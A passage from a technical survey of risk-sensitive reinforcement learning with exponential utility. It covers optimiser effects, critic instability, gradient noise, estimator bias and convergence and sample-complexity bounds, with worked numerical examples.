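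Most deep reinforcement learning uses the optimiser Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Doubling every gradient therefore barely changes the updates. Adam would cancel the constant factor of the plain exponential objective and, as long as p changes slowly, much of the entropic slope. With its usual settings, the running estimate covers roughly the last thousand updates, so Adam lags behind faster changes. It also adds a small constant, usually 10^−8, to the divisor, so it can't restore gradients far below that size.

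Adam can also create an effect of its own. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between encouraging correct responses and discouraging wrong ones while training language models. Weighting successes more made the models' output less random, and weighting failures more made it more random. They attribute this to advantages that don't sum to zero, which leave a tiny push on every word the model never sampled. Ordinary gradient descent keeps this push negligible, but Adam scales it up to a full step.

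If the agent estimates E[exp(βR)] from a batch, the entropic advantages sum to zero over that batch. Without a baseline, the plain objective's weights, exp(βR)/β, all have the same sign as β, so they cannot sum to zero. By the same reasoning, Adam might spread out a risk-averse policy and sharpen a risk-seeking one under the plain objective, although Decugis and colleagues did not study it.

Tuning the learning rate does not remove every difference in practice. Noorani and colleagues trained agents on CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, using the plain exponential form of REINFORCE with Adam and the best of five learning rates. Over ten runs, the agents with β = −0.1 and β = +0.1 both converged faster than the risk-neutral one. Noise in the gradient estimates is a better candidate explanation than the reweighting in the table, which should have opposite effects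 for opposite signs of β. A badly chosen step size is also an unlikely cause, given the tuning.

### Why the effect survives when tasks share parameters

With several tasks, the slope can differ from task to task, so it no longer acts as a common step size. Jiang and colleagues compute a certainty equivalent for each prompt and then average them. In success-or-failure tasks, the gradient is therefore the average of slope(pᵢ)·∇pᵢ, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. At β = −4, a task solved 99% of the time has 35 times the weight of one solved 1% of the time. At β = +4 the ratio is reversed, and at β = 0 the two weights are equal.

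Suppose these two tasks share a parameter that raises the log-odds of success on the hard task and lowers them equally on the easy one. The two success rates change in opposite directions at the same rate, p(1 − p) = 0.0099, so the risk-neutral gradient is exactly zero. At β = +4 the gradient is +0.042, in favour of the hard task, and at β = −4 it is −0.042. No positive step size turns one of these gradients into another. If the model also has parameters specific to each task, it can eventually solve both, and every β has the same optimum, but the learners with β = +4 and β = −4 still start by moving the shared parameter in opposite directions.

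Adam doesn't undo this reweighting, because it scales the update to a shared parameter using only the sum of the two tasks' gradients. If each task had its own parameters, Adam could undo much of the reweighting, since it scales each parameter's update separately.

The effect also depends on where the logarithm is applied. If the agent takes one certainty equivalent over all tasks together, the objective depends only on the average success rate, so its slope is the same for every task and the transformation only changes the step size. Granados and Pacheco's objective works this way, applying a single logarithm over all starting states. If returns take more than two values, however, β can change the direction of the gradient even within one task.

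Most experiments on the reweighting itself use language models, and they are relevant to exponential utility through its limits at extreme β. As β grows, the entropic slope approaches 1/(βp), where p is the success rate, so the objective behaves like the average logarithm of p. As β becomes very negative, the slope approaches 1/(|β|(1 − p)), which corresponds to minimising the average logarithm of the failure rate, 1 − p.

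*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on an approximation to the average log success rate. Its advantage for a response with reward r is (r − p)/p, where p is the success rate on that input. This is β times the entropic advantage in the limit of large β. The weight 1/p puts more emphasis on hard inputs than the ordinary objective does, and the paper reports "very different optimization dynamics" as a result. By one measure, the trained models needed up to 20 times fewer attempts at test time than models trained with GRPO.

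Heckel and colleagues tested the same 1/p weight, along with others that favour hard prompts. They first used an arithmetic puzzle on which the model started at about 2.5% success. All the weights performed about equally until success reached roughly 74%, around step 150 to 200. Then the standard weights levelled off, while those favouring hard prompts continued to about 80%. On mathematics problems, where training started from 30 to 40% success, the choice of weight made no notable difference.

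The gap on the puzzle opened late, whereas the single-task calculation predicts that a learner that values rare successes will lead early. This may be because nearly all the prompts were hard at first, so the weighting mostly scaled them by a common factor. It changed the balance between prompts only once some had become easy while others were still hard.

Part of the gain also came from penalizing the sampled responses to a prompt when all of them fail. The 1/p rule does this as Heckel and colleagues apply it, whereas the entropic advantage is zero in that case. When Heckel and colleagues removed this penalty from a related weighting, training became less stable and the results got worse. A smaller step size restored stability but not performance. The version without this penalty still beat GRPO.

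Decugis and colleagues describe a weighting by its focus, the success rate at which a prompt has the largest effect on the model. For the entropic objective, one of the weightings they catalogue, their formula gives a focus of p = 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which is 12% for β = +4, 50% for β = 0 and 88% for β = −4.

In the software-engineering experiment, the standard weighting mostly turned prompts the agent solved about half the time into reliably solved ones, while weightings with a lower focus directed more of the learning to hard prompts. The formula predicts that a risk-averse objective should instead concentrate updates on prompts the agent already solves most of the time, but these experiments with hard-prompt weightings do not test that directly.

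### Critics that vanish or explode

So far each weight has come from the returns of whole episodes. Actor-critic algorithms instead train a second network, the critic, to estimate values, and use its estimates to improve the policy, or actor. A risk-sensitive critic cannot simply learn V_β from single transitions, because the logarithm of one sample is a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. The usual solution is to learn the exponential value Z = exp(βQ_β), which is an ordinary average and obeys

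Z(s,a) = exp(βr) · E[Z(s′,a′)],

where a′ is the policy's next action. The critic minimises the squared difference between the two sides on sampled transitions.

Granados and Pacheco tested such a critic on CartPole at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, for 200,000 steps each, alongside the standard risk-neutral algorithm DQN. CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so this test comes close to holding the optimal policy fixed across β. For negative β, the value estimates and gradients were almost zero. For positive β, both were orders of magnitude larger than DQN's. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

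Much of this comes from the scale of the numbers. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiment, the return of a long episode approaches 100. At β = 1 the critic would have to output e^100, about 3 × 10^43, which is beyond the range of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use. At β = −1 the target is e^−100, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

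The equation for Z makes the second problem worse. Setting Z to zero everywhere satisfies it at every step except the last, where the episode ends and Z must equal 1. The only signal about success or failure therefore enters at the end of an episode and, ignoring discounting, shrinks by a factor of e at each step back. Twenty steps before the fall, it is about 2 × 10^−9. A critic that outputs zero everywhere has almost no error to learn from, and it assigns good and bad actions the same value.

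These agents had this problem even though they used AdamW, a variant of the adaptive optimiser Adam. A plausible reason is that the constant added to Adam's divisor is much larger than these gradients, which keeps the updates small. Rescaling also can't fix an output that has overflowed or is practically the same for every action.

### Learning the logarithm instead

The first part of Granados and Pacheco's three-part remedy is to have the critic network output L(s,a), the logarithm of Z, so that L/β estimates the certainty equivalent. In CartPole at β = −1, the critic then has to output about −100 rather than e^−100.

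The squared error is still between exponentials, however. Let x be the critic's output for the current state and action, and y the target, βr plus its output for the next ones. The gradient is then proportional to

e^x(e^x − e^y) ∇L.

The next part of the remedy factors out the larger exponential, which turns this into e^(x + max(x,y)) · f(x,y) · ∇L, with

f(x,y) = 1 − e^(y−x) if x ≥ y, and e^(x−y) − 1 otherwise.

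The function f always lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the gap between prediction and target. If x = −50 and y = −49, for example, f is −0.63, which is a usable error signal. Multiplying it by the factor in front, e^−99, would reduce it to almost zero.

The algorithm therefore subtracts a constant z from the exponent x + max(x,y). For positive β, z is the largest such exponent in the current batch of transitions, and for negative β it is the smallest. Subtracting z multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same number, which preserves their relative weights but in effect sets a new step size for each batch.

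The third part clips what remains of the exponent to a fixed range, with a limit of 5 in the robot experiments described below. Unlike subtracting z, clipping changes the relative weights, because no transition can count more than e^5 (about 148) times as much as another before the factor f is applied. If an action leads to two equally likely outcomes and clipping makes their weights equal, the critic settles midway between the two log-values, which is the risk-neutral answer. Clipping can therefore remove some of the risk sensitivity.

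This side effect cannot matter much in CartPole, because its outcomes are not random. With the new critic, all four settings learned optimal policies, and L/β was close to DQN's values. The objective and the values of β were the same as before, so the earlier failures came from the learning process. The experiment changed the output, the normalisation and the clipping together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

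Their full algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic (rsEAC), combines this critic with a deterministic actor and builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control tasks such as moving robot joints. The actor changes each action in the direction that raises L/β, so no exponential appears in its update. The exact gradient would also weight states by the shifted probabilities described earlier, but rsEAC uses states as they occur in its stored experience, which removes that part of the reweighting. Granados and Pacheco prove that this approximate update never makes the policy worse if the steps are small enough and the policy has separate parameters for each state.

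The first test of rsEAC was a pendulum-balancing task with noise added to the reward on one side of the track. Over five runs, the agent sought out the noisy side at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1, with high returns in both cases. R-AC, the plain exponential actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues, was numerically unstable, had low returns, and showed no clear risk preference.

The harder tests used three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant). Each robot could earn reward by moving in either direction, but one direction led into a region where the reward included noise with a standard deviation of 10 (7 for Ant). A risk-averse agent should therefore go the other way. Over ten runs of a million steps each, rsEAC mostly avoided the noisy regions and outperformed R-AC on all three robots. It performed similarly by the end of training to mean-variance policy iteration,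 a method that penalises the variance of rewards, and better on Ant.

The comparison with R-AC is slightly uneven. Granados and Pacheco chose β for rsEAC from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025, and for R-AC from −1, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.01. The R-AC options left out −0.0025, the mildest setting, where an exponential without numerical safeguards is least likely to fail. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, each step in the noisy region lowers the certainty equivalent by 50|β|. This is 2.5 at β = −0.05 but only 0.125 at β = −0.0025, so the setting least likely to cause numerical failure also gives the agent much less reason to avoid the noise.

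## Noise in the gradient estimate

Even when the exponentials stay within numerical range, an agent has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes. Another batch of episodes under the same policy would give a different estimate. The gradient variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

### Why the ratio matters

Low variance alone does little to make a gradient estimate useful. Dividing every update by 100 divides the variance by 10,000, but it also divides the true gradient by 100, so the effect is the same as using a smaller step size. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) therefore uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which rescaling does not change. For each parameter, this ratio is the size of the expected update divided by the update's standard deviation. The paper cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake (2008) in which the ratio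 tracked learning performance when the number of evaluations was fixed.

According to *SPEED-RL* (2025), the ratio governs the expected improvement from a single gradient step. Let g be the true gradient, V the variance of its estimate and L a bound on the objective's curvature. A step of size η then improves the objective on average by at least

η‖g‖² − (Lη²/2)(‖g‖² + V).

With the best step size η, this equals the noise-free improvement, ‖g‖²/(2L), divided by 1 + V/‖g‖². If V is nine times ‖g‖², the improvement is a tenth of what it would be without noise. Averaging the gradient estimate over N independent episodes divides V by N.

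Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculate V/‖g‖² exactly for several classes of control task and find that it typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, sometimes without bound. A fair comparison between values of β therefore has to hold the policy fixed, because otherwise one agent's gradient estimates may be noisier simply because it has learned more.

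### The built-in baseline

Researchers disagree about how the exponential affects this noise. Nass, Belousov and Peters argue in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* that the exponential automatically supplies a baseline and so lowers the variance. Noorani and colleagues make a similar claim, but Granados and Pacheco say the same kind of estimator has high variance.

Nass and colleagues start from the limit of small β, in which the gradient of the entropic risk measure becomes E[(R − E[R])∇log π]. This is the ordinary policy gradient with the average return as a baseline, and they conclude that the risk-sensitive version has lower variance than the ordinary one. But the average of ∇log π is zero, so the expression equals E[R∇log π] exactly. Two formulas for the same average cannot show which estimator scatters less. That depends on the weight given to a single episode:

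(1/β)exp(β(R − ρ_β)) = 1/β + (R − ρ_β) + (β/2)(R − ρ_β)² + …

The second term contains the baseline, ρ_β. The first term averages to zero over many episodes but not within a single episode, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action worth 10 and an action worth 0, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the better action. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the other. A single episode gives these gradient estimates:

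| Weight on the episode | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| R − E[R] | 2.50 | 0 |
| Exponential weight, β = −0.1 | 2.31 | 5.00 |
| Exponential weight, β = −0.01 | 2.50 | 50.00 |
| Exponential weight minus 1/β, β = −0.1 | 2.31 | 0 |

The raw exponential weight gives a noisier gradient estimate than plain REINFORCE, and the noise grows as the agent becomes less risk-sensitive. Subtracting 1/β reduces the noise, and in this example removes all of it because the two actions are equally likely. Nass and colleagues mention subtracting an additive baseline "to further reduce variance", but here that step accounts for the whole reduction, because the ρ_β inside the exponential only multiplies every weight by the same number.

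Their own experiments don't show a reduction either. In a simulated badminton task with 35 trials per update, the learning curves looked noisier for risk-averse agents, although the agents with β = −1 and β = −2 ended with higher average returns than the risk-neutral one.

Noorani and colleagues expand the unnormalised weight as exp(βR)/β = 1/β + R + βR²/2 + … and call every term except R a baseline. But a baseline must not depend on the action, and βR²/2 does, because it contains the sampled return. This term adds (β/2)∇E[R²] to the expected gradient. If the higher-order terms contributed nothing to the expected gradient, the agent would follow the risk-neutral gradient at every β and would not be risk-sensitive.

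Only the constant 1/β acts as a baseline. At β = −0.1 it subtracts 10 from every return, which can reduce noise when returns are positive. At β = +0.1 it adds 10, which makes the noise worse. The constant therefore does not explain why the agents trained with these two values both learned faster than the risk-neutral agent in CartPole. In the same experiment, Noorani and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding an ordinary baseline to REINFORCE, which suggests that the risk-neutral agent was not slower for lack of one. They report the variance of the total reward, not of the gradient estimates.

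Another possible explanation is which actions get the largest weights. At β = −0.1, an action just before the pole falls has a weight of −9.0, while one with 50 points still to come has a weight of −0.07, so the updates mostly discourage the actions that precede a failure. At β = +0.1, the weights are 11 and 1,484, so the updates mostly reinforce actions followed by long survival. Either pattern could help in CartPole, but the experiment did not isolate their effects.

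### Returns with two outcomes

With a valid baseline in place, the effect of β on noise depends on the distribution of returns. For success-or-failure rewards there is no effect, provided that the agent knows E[exp(βR)] exactly. The entropic advantage is then

A_β(r) = k(r − p),

where r is 1 or 0, p is the success rate and k is the slope of the entropic objective in p. Every sample is k times its risk-neutral counterpart, so the mean and the standard deviation grow or shrink together.

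For a policy whose parameter is the log-odds of success, the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate from one episode is √(p(1 − p))/|1 − 2p|, where p is the success rate. At a 1% success rate, this ratio is 0.10 for β = −4, 0 and +4. A larger step size would therefore speed up the risk-averse agent's slow improvement from 1% without making the estimates noisier relative to the signal.

Estimating E[exp(βR)] from the batch changes this slightly, because k then varies with the number of successes. In a batch of 16 at β = +4, one success has an advantage of 2.9, while two successes have a combined advantage of 3.0. At β = −4, a second success doubles the combined advantage from 0.25 to 0.49. A batch with no successes gives no update at any β, which happens 85% of the time at a 1% success rate.

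### Normally distributed returns

Exponential weights become much more uneven when returns are normally distributed. A standard measure of this is the effective sample share, (E[w])²/E[w²] for weights w. If the share is 10%, a weighted average over 1,000 episodes is about as precise as an unweighted one over 100. For w = exp(βR) and a normal return with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

E[w] = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2) and E[w²] = exp(2βμ + 2β²σ²),

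so the share is exp(−(βσ)²). It is the same for both signs of β.

To see what this does to a gradient, take a one-step task in which the return equals the action, and the policy draws the action from a normal distribution with adjustable mean θ and fixed standard deviation σ. The certainty equivalent is θ + βσ²/2. Its gradient in θ is 1 at every β, so any difference between agents is pure noise. With 1/β subtracted from the weights, the variance of a single-episode estimate works out as

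(e^x(1 + 4x) − 1 − 2x)/x − 1, where x = (βσ)².

| \|β\|σ | Effective sample share | Variance of one estimate | Episodes needed to match one risk-neutral episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 229 | 114 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 33,310 | 16,655 |

The baseline does not fix the estimator's noise problem when |β|σ is large. The effective sample share understates this problem by about half, because the episodes with the largest weights also have unusually large values of ∇log π.

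Longer episodes reduce the share further. If each of T steps adds independent noise with standard deviation σ₁, the variance of the return is Tσ₁² and the share is exp(−β²σ₁²T). In Granados and Pacheco's robot tasks, each step in the noisy region adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 10. After 100 steps at that maximum, ignoring discounting, the share is 94% at β = −0.0025 but about 10⁻¹¹ at β = −0.05. This supports their objection to weighting whole episodes by the exponentiated return, a weighting that rsEAC avoids.

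A sensible rule for choosing β can still produce a very noisy gradient estimate. Jonnalagadda and colleagues first measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a risk-neutral agent's return, then set β to c|μ|/σ², with c between −1 and 1. This makes the variance term proportional to the size of the mean, but it also makes |β|σ equal to |cμ|/σ. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and c = −1, |β|σ is 5, and the share for normal returns is again about 10⁻¹¹. Their algorithm does not weight episodes exponentially, but a policy-gradient agent that did so and used this rule would learn almost nothing from most of its data. Keeping the share above 37% requires |β| below 1/σ.

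### Returns with a floor or a ceiling

Many tasks have a worst possible return but a long upper tail, or the reverse. Negative β compresses an upper tail, since exp(βR) can never exceed its value at the floor. Positive β stretches it. If returns follow an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a standard deviation σ equal to its mean, the effective sample share is

(1 − 2βσ)/(1 − βσ)².

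At βσ = −3 this is still 44%, compared with 0.01% for normal returns. For positive β, the variance of the weights becomes infinite at βσ = 0.5. *Follow the Winners* (2026) gives a condition equivalent to βσ < 1 for the exponential objective to exist. When βσ is between 0.5 and 1, the agent therefore has a well-defined objective but estimates it with infinite variance.

Compression can also make a risk-averse agent's gradient much less noisy than a risk-neutral agent's. Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, a policy chooses them with equal probability, and each action also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding a jackpot of 1,000. A is better at every β, and the jackpots carry no information about which action is better. A risk-neutral agent that uses the average return as its baseline needs about 4,000 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. At β = −1, the jackpot's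 advantage is only 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 13 for a single episode.

If equally rare losses of 1,000 replace the jackpots, the agent with β = +1 benefits instead. The agent with β = −1 needs about 5,700 episodes, because almost its whole gradient comes from the one episode in a thousand that contains a loss. A floor doesn't prevent this, because as β goes to minus infinity, the effective sample share approaches the probability of the worst outcome, however mild that outcome is.

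### The logarithm of a sample average

So far the noise has been scatter around the right answer. Estimating the certainty equivalent itself also brings a systematic error. The obvious estimate from m episodes is

(1/β) log((1/m) Σ exp(βRᵢ)).

The logarithm is concave, so the average of its values over many batches lies below its value at the true mean. Dividing by β reverses the inequality when β is negative. As Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove, the estimate is too high on average for a risk-averse agent and too low for a risk-seeking one, at every m, unless the return is certain. To leading order, the error is

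−Var(X)/(2β m E[X]²), where X = exp(βR).

The ratio Var(X)/E[X]² equals 1/share − 1, so an uneven set of weights increases this bias along with the scatter.

At β = −0.1, an even gamble between 10 and 0 has a certainty equivalent of 3.80, but estimates from small samples are too high on average. With one sampled return (m = 1), the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is the return itself and averages 5, the risk-neutral value. With m = 2 the average is 4.40. An agent that compared this average with a sure payment of 4 would take the gamble, although the sure payment is better under its own objective. The bias falls to about 0.1 at m = 10.

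Bias affects a comparison of two similar policies less, because much of it cancels. Jonnalagadda and colleagues analyse an actor that shifts all its parameters slightly in one direction and then in the opposite direction, and compares the two resulting estimates. When the bias varies smoothly with the policy, the leading error in the gradient is only of order 1/m, rather than the 1/(cm) one might expect from dividing by the perturbation size c.

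### Averaging before taking the logarithm

A critic can avoid the bias by learning the average of the exponential and only then taking the logarithm. It can learn this average from single transitions using the recursion for the exponential value Z, known as the multiplicative Bellman equation.

With discounting, the version that Noorani and colleagues use raises the next state's value to the power γ, so the equation holds only approximately. If the gamble lies one step ahead, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, the discounted return has a certainty equivalent of 3.52, but the recursion gives 3.42. The error always makes a risk-averse agent's values too low and a risk-seeking agent's too high, and it disappears at γ = 1. Removing the bias also doesn't fix the uneven weights or keep exponential critics from vanishing or exploding.

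A two-timescale method updates an average quickly and the policy slowly. The agent keeps a running average M of exp(βR), moves it a small fraction a towards each new value, and uses M in place of the expectation. With a = 0.01 and a fixed policy, M is as precise as an average over 199 episodes, which reduces the gamble's bias to about 0.005. The policy must change little over 1/a episodes, or M will lag behind it. For endless, undiscounted tasks, Noorani and colleagues describe two-timescale updates that converge to the best fixed policy when β is small enough.

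### A variational critic and its bias

Jonnalagadda and colleagues remove the exponential from the critic's target altogether. Let W(s′) be β times the value of the next state, p the true distribution of next states and q any other distribution. The dual form of the entropic risk measure gives

log E_p[exp(W)] ≥ E_q[W] − D(q‖p).

The right-hand side contains only averages, apart from the penalty. It equals the left-hand side when q is the true distribution reweighted by exp(W), the same shifted distribution that the adversary or helper would choose.

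Computing the penalty would require p, which the agent does not know. The algorithm therefore trains q to predict the observed transitions and replaces the penalty with the log-probability that q gives to the next state. Its target for a transition is

βr + γ(W(s′) + log q(s′|s)).

A single transition is enough to calculate this, and no exponential can overflow. But training q on observed transitions moves it towards p, not towards the reweighted distribution. The average target then becomes βr + γ(E_p[W] − H), where H is the entropy of the next state. Jonnalagadda and colleagues point out that this is ordinary risk-neutral learning with an entropy term added to the reward. The target no longer includes the difference between log E_p[exp(W)] and E_p[W], which provided the risk adjustment.

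In units of reward, the entropy term is −γH/β, which produces the bonus at negative β and the penalty at positive β in CliffWalking. Suppose a transition leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and γ is close to 1. At β = −0.1, the critic's value is 5 + 0.69/0.1, or 11.9, which is higher than the best outcome; the correct value is 3.80. At β = +0.1, the critic's value is −1.9 instead of 6.20. Weaker risk sensitivity makes the error larger because H is divided by a smaller |β|.

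The paper proves a bound on the total bias and states that neither more data nor a better model can remove the bias. Both parts of the bias vanish when transitions are deterministic, but then there is no environmental risk for the agent to avoid.

In the paper's diabetes simulator experiment, the agent with β = −0.01 kept blood glucose stable, while the risk-neutral baseline drove it dangerously low. Jonnalagadda and colleagues attribute the difference to a penalty on the variance of returns. The critic's target contains no such penalty, so the entropy term or some other difference in training may be responsible.

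## How many steps and samples convergence takes

A noisy gradient slows training, but the total time also depends on how many updates the agent needs. Papers on risk-sensitive learning measure this number in different units. When the model of the environment is known, they count sweeps, each a round of updates over all states and actions. For policy-gradient methods, they count iterations, each a change to the policy's parameters. When the agent must learn how its environment behaves, they count samples, each an observed transition or episode. Risk sensitivity does not increase the standard bound on sweeps, but it can multiply the worst-case number of samples by millions. The theory for iterations is much weaker, and most of the evidence about them comes from learning curves.

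### Sweeps with a known model

Value iteration starts from a guess for every state and action, usually zero, and repeatedly applies the update

Q(s,a) ← r + (γ/β) log E[exp(β max Q(s′,a′))],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the update of the nested criterion, and its contraction property holds at every β: each sweep leaves the largest error at no more than γ times its previous size.

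*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* turns this into a count. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value is within ε of the optimum after

log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / log(1/γ)

sweeps. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 this is 104 sweeps. After 176 sweeps, the policy that acts greedily on the values is also within 0.1 of the best. A better proof could not improve the rate in general, because an error that is the same in every state shrinks by exactly γ per sweep at every β. In an undiscounted task of H steps, backward recursion takes H steps, again whatever the value of β.

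### Regret during learning

An agent without a model has to try actions to find out what they do. Its regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best certainty equivalent and that of the policy it used. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved the first regret bounds for exponential utility. They considered tasks with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1.

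Their algorithms estimate the average of the exponentiated return for each state and action, then shift the estimate by a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. The shift is upwards for positive β and downwards for negative β, because a smaller exponential means a higher certainty equivalent for a risk-averse agent. Over T steps in total, the regret of their version of Q-learning is at most of the order

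((e^(3u) − 1)/u) × √(H⁴SAT), with u = |β|H²,

apart from logarithmic factors. As β approaches zero, the first factor tends to 3 and the bound becomes a risk-neutral one. Otherwise it grows exponentially, at the same rate for both signs of β.

The certainty equivalent always lies between 0 and H, so each episode adds at most H to the regret, and the units of the objective therefore do not explain the exponential growth in |β| and H. Fei and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, the regret of any algorithm that achieves √T growth must depend exponentially on |β| and H.

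Their upper bound was still far too high. With β = 0.1 and H = 100, u is 1,000 and the first factor is about 10^1300. Essakine and Vernade (2026) explain in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* that such analyses convert exponentials back to ordinary values at each step, which lets errors compound over the episode. In 2021 Fei and three co-authors avoided this by working with the exponentials throughout, which reduced the factor to (e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), or about 2,200 in the same example.

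### Samples needed to find a good policy

Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to output a policy within ε of the best with a stated probability. It doesn't include losses during learning.

For discounted tasks under the nested criterion, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. This removes the problem of exploration. Even so, the worst case requires at least on the order of

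SA · exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (β²ε²)

samples. The paper's own algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then runs value iteration on the estimated model. Its original guarantee had twice the exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the extra exponential factor. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is only polynomial in 1/(1 − γ).

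Essakine and Vernade treat tasks of fixed length in which the agent has no simulator and must play whole episodes. Their lower bound is of the order

SAH · exp(|β|G) / (β²ε²)

episodes, where G is the largest total reward that any episode can produce. Their algorithm matches its exponential factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most H, but it can be much smaller. A task that pays a single reward of 1 at the end has G = 1 however long it lasts, so even β = −4 gives an exponential factor of only 55.

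For |β| = 0.1 and G = 100, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. This exaggerates the cost compared with a risk-neutral agent, because β² also appears in the denominator. The full expression, which appears both in the lower bound of Essakine and Vernade and in the upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues, is

(e^x + e^(−x) − 2) / β²,

where x is |β| times the largest possible return. As β approaches zero, the expression tends to the square of the largest return. Relative to that limit, the number of samples rises by 9% at x = 1, by a factor of 5.9 at x = 5, by 220 at x = 10 and by 1.2 million at x = 20. Mild risk sensitivity therefore costs little even in the worst case.

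### The rare outcome behind the exponential

A simpler problem shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose an agent runs one policy for N episodes, averages w = exp(βR), takes the logarithm and divides by β. To a first approximation, its estimate of the certainty equivalent has a standard error of

(1/|β|) × √(Var(w) / (N · E[w]²)).

The ratio Var(w)/E[w]² is large when the effective sample share is small. Setting the standard error to 1 gives the number of episodes needed:

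| Return | β = −0.1 | β = 0 | β = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100, equally likely | 100 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 100 once in 22,000 episodes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 551,000 |
| 0 once in 22,000 episodes, otherwise 100 | 551,000 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the risk-seeking agent gives the return of 100 a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, which offsets its probability of 1 in 22,000. This one outcome therefore contributes as much to the average of w as all the others together, and raises the certainty equivalent from 0 to 6.93. But an agent that runs 22,000 episodes has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would then estimate the certainty equivalent as 0. Missing the outcome barely affects the risk-neutral agent's estimate, because it adds only 0.0045 to the mean.

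The third row shows the opposite case, where a failure that a risk-averse agent will rarely observe lowers its certainty equivalent by 6.93.

These are the hardest possible distributions for returns between 0 and 100. The original analysis of the discounted case had twice the exponent because it combined the widest possible spread of weights with the smallest possible average weight. The two can't occur together, because the average reaches its minimum only when every weight equals that minimum, which leaves no spread. Bahrami and colleagues use an inequality that limits the variance for a given average, which halves the exponent.

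The lower bounds use tasks built around the same kind of outcome. In the task of Essakine and Vernade, the agent decides how long to wait, then picks a path through a tree and a final action. It ends either in a state that pays a reward at every remaining step (success) or in one that pays nothing (failure). Success has a probability of about e^(−βH) when β is positive, and failure has a probability of about e^(−|β|H) when β is negative. One combination of time, path and action has a slightly higher chance of success than the rest. To find it, the agent has to test on the order of HSA combinations, each enough times to compare how often a very rare event occurs.

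### What the bounds leave open on ordinary tasks

A worst-case bound guarantees that some task is this hard, but it does not rank agents on any particular task. In the first row of the table, the risk-sensitive agents need 1/25 as many episodes as the risk-neutral one. If the chance of the 100 rose from 50% to 60%, the certainty equivalent of that gamble at β = −0.1 would rise only from 6.93 to 9.16, while the mean would rise from 50 to 60. Errors in the estimated probability therefore matter much more to the risk-neutral agent. In a fully deterministic task, one sample of each action in each state gives an exact model at every β.

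The bounds also measure success by the agent's own objective. A risk-seeking agent that overlooks the rare 100 falls short by 6.93 in certainty equivalent but by only 0.0045 in average return, so it may miss the bound's accuracy target and still be almost optimal on the original task. The same is true of a risk-averse agent that overlooks a one-in-22,000 failure, although avoiding such failures may be the reason for choosing a negative β.

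*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* includes a small test on RiverSwim, a chain of eight states. Moving left is reliable and earns 0.05 at the left end, while moving right is unreliable but earns 1 at the right end. With γ = 0.95, the algorithm received 160 to 1,600 samples, spread evenly over states and actions, in 1,000 runs per setting. It needed more samples to reach a given error at β = −1 than at β = 0, and many more at β = −1.25.

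The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but its size does not. At β = −1, Bahrami and colleagues' theorem requires at least 3.6 × 10^11 samples for 90% confidence. The experiment also does not isolate learning speed, because the best policy and the meaning of a given error can both change with β.

### Convergence of exponential-utility Q-learning

Q-learning updates its values from each transition as it occurs, without a model. The nested update is hard to do this way because its logarithm is outside the expectation. Thoppe and colleagues give two solutions for risk-averse agents. They discount inside the exponential, which amounts to replacing β with γβ in the value iteration update.

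Their one-timescale algorithm stores x = exp(βQ) and moves x(s,a) a small step towards

exp(βr) × (min x(s′,a′))^γ.

The minimum replaces the usual maximum because, with negative β, a smaller x means a higher value. A single transition gives an unbiased sample of this target. The two-timescale algorithm keeps a fast-moving average g of exp(β(r + γ max Q(s′,a′))) and moves Q more slowly towards (1/β) log g. It needs more computation because each step updates the whole table of Q-values, whereas the one-timescale algorithm updates a single entry.

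Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one to the nested optimum, even when the data come from one continuous stream of experience. The proof requires that the agent keep visiting every state and action and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Earlier proofs for exponential-utility Q-learning concerned the long-run average in undiscounted tasks. Thoppe and colleagues also derive a convergence rate close to 1/√n after n updates for the two-timescale algorithm, but only when the sampled states and actions are independent.

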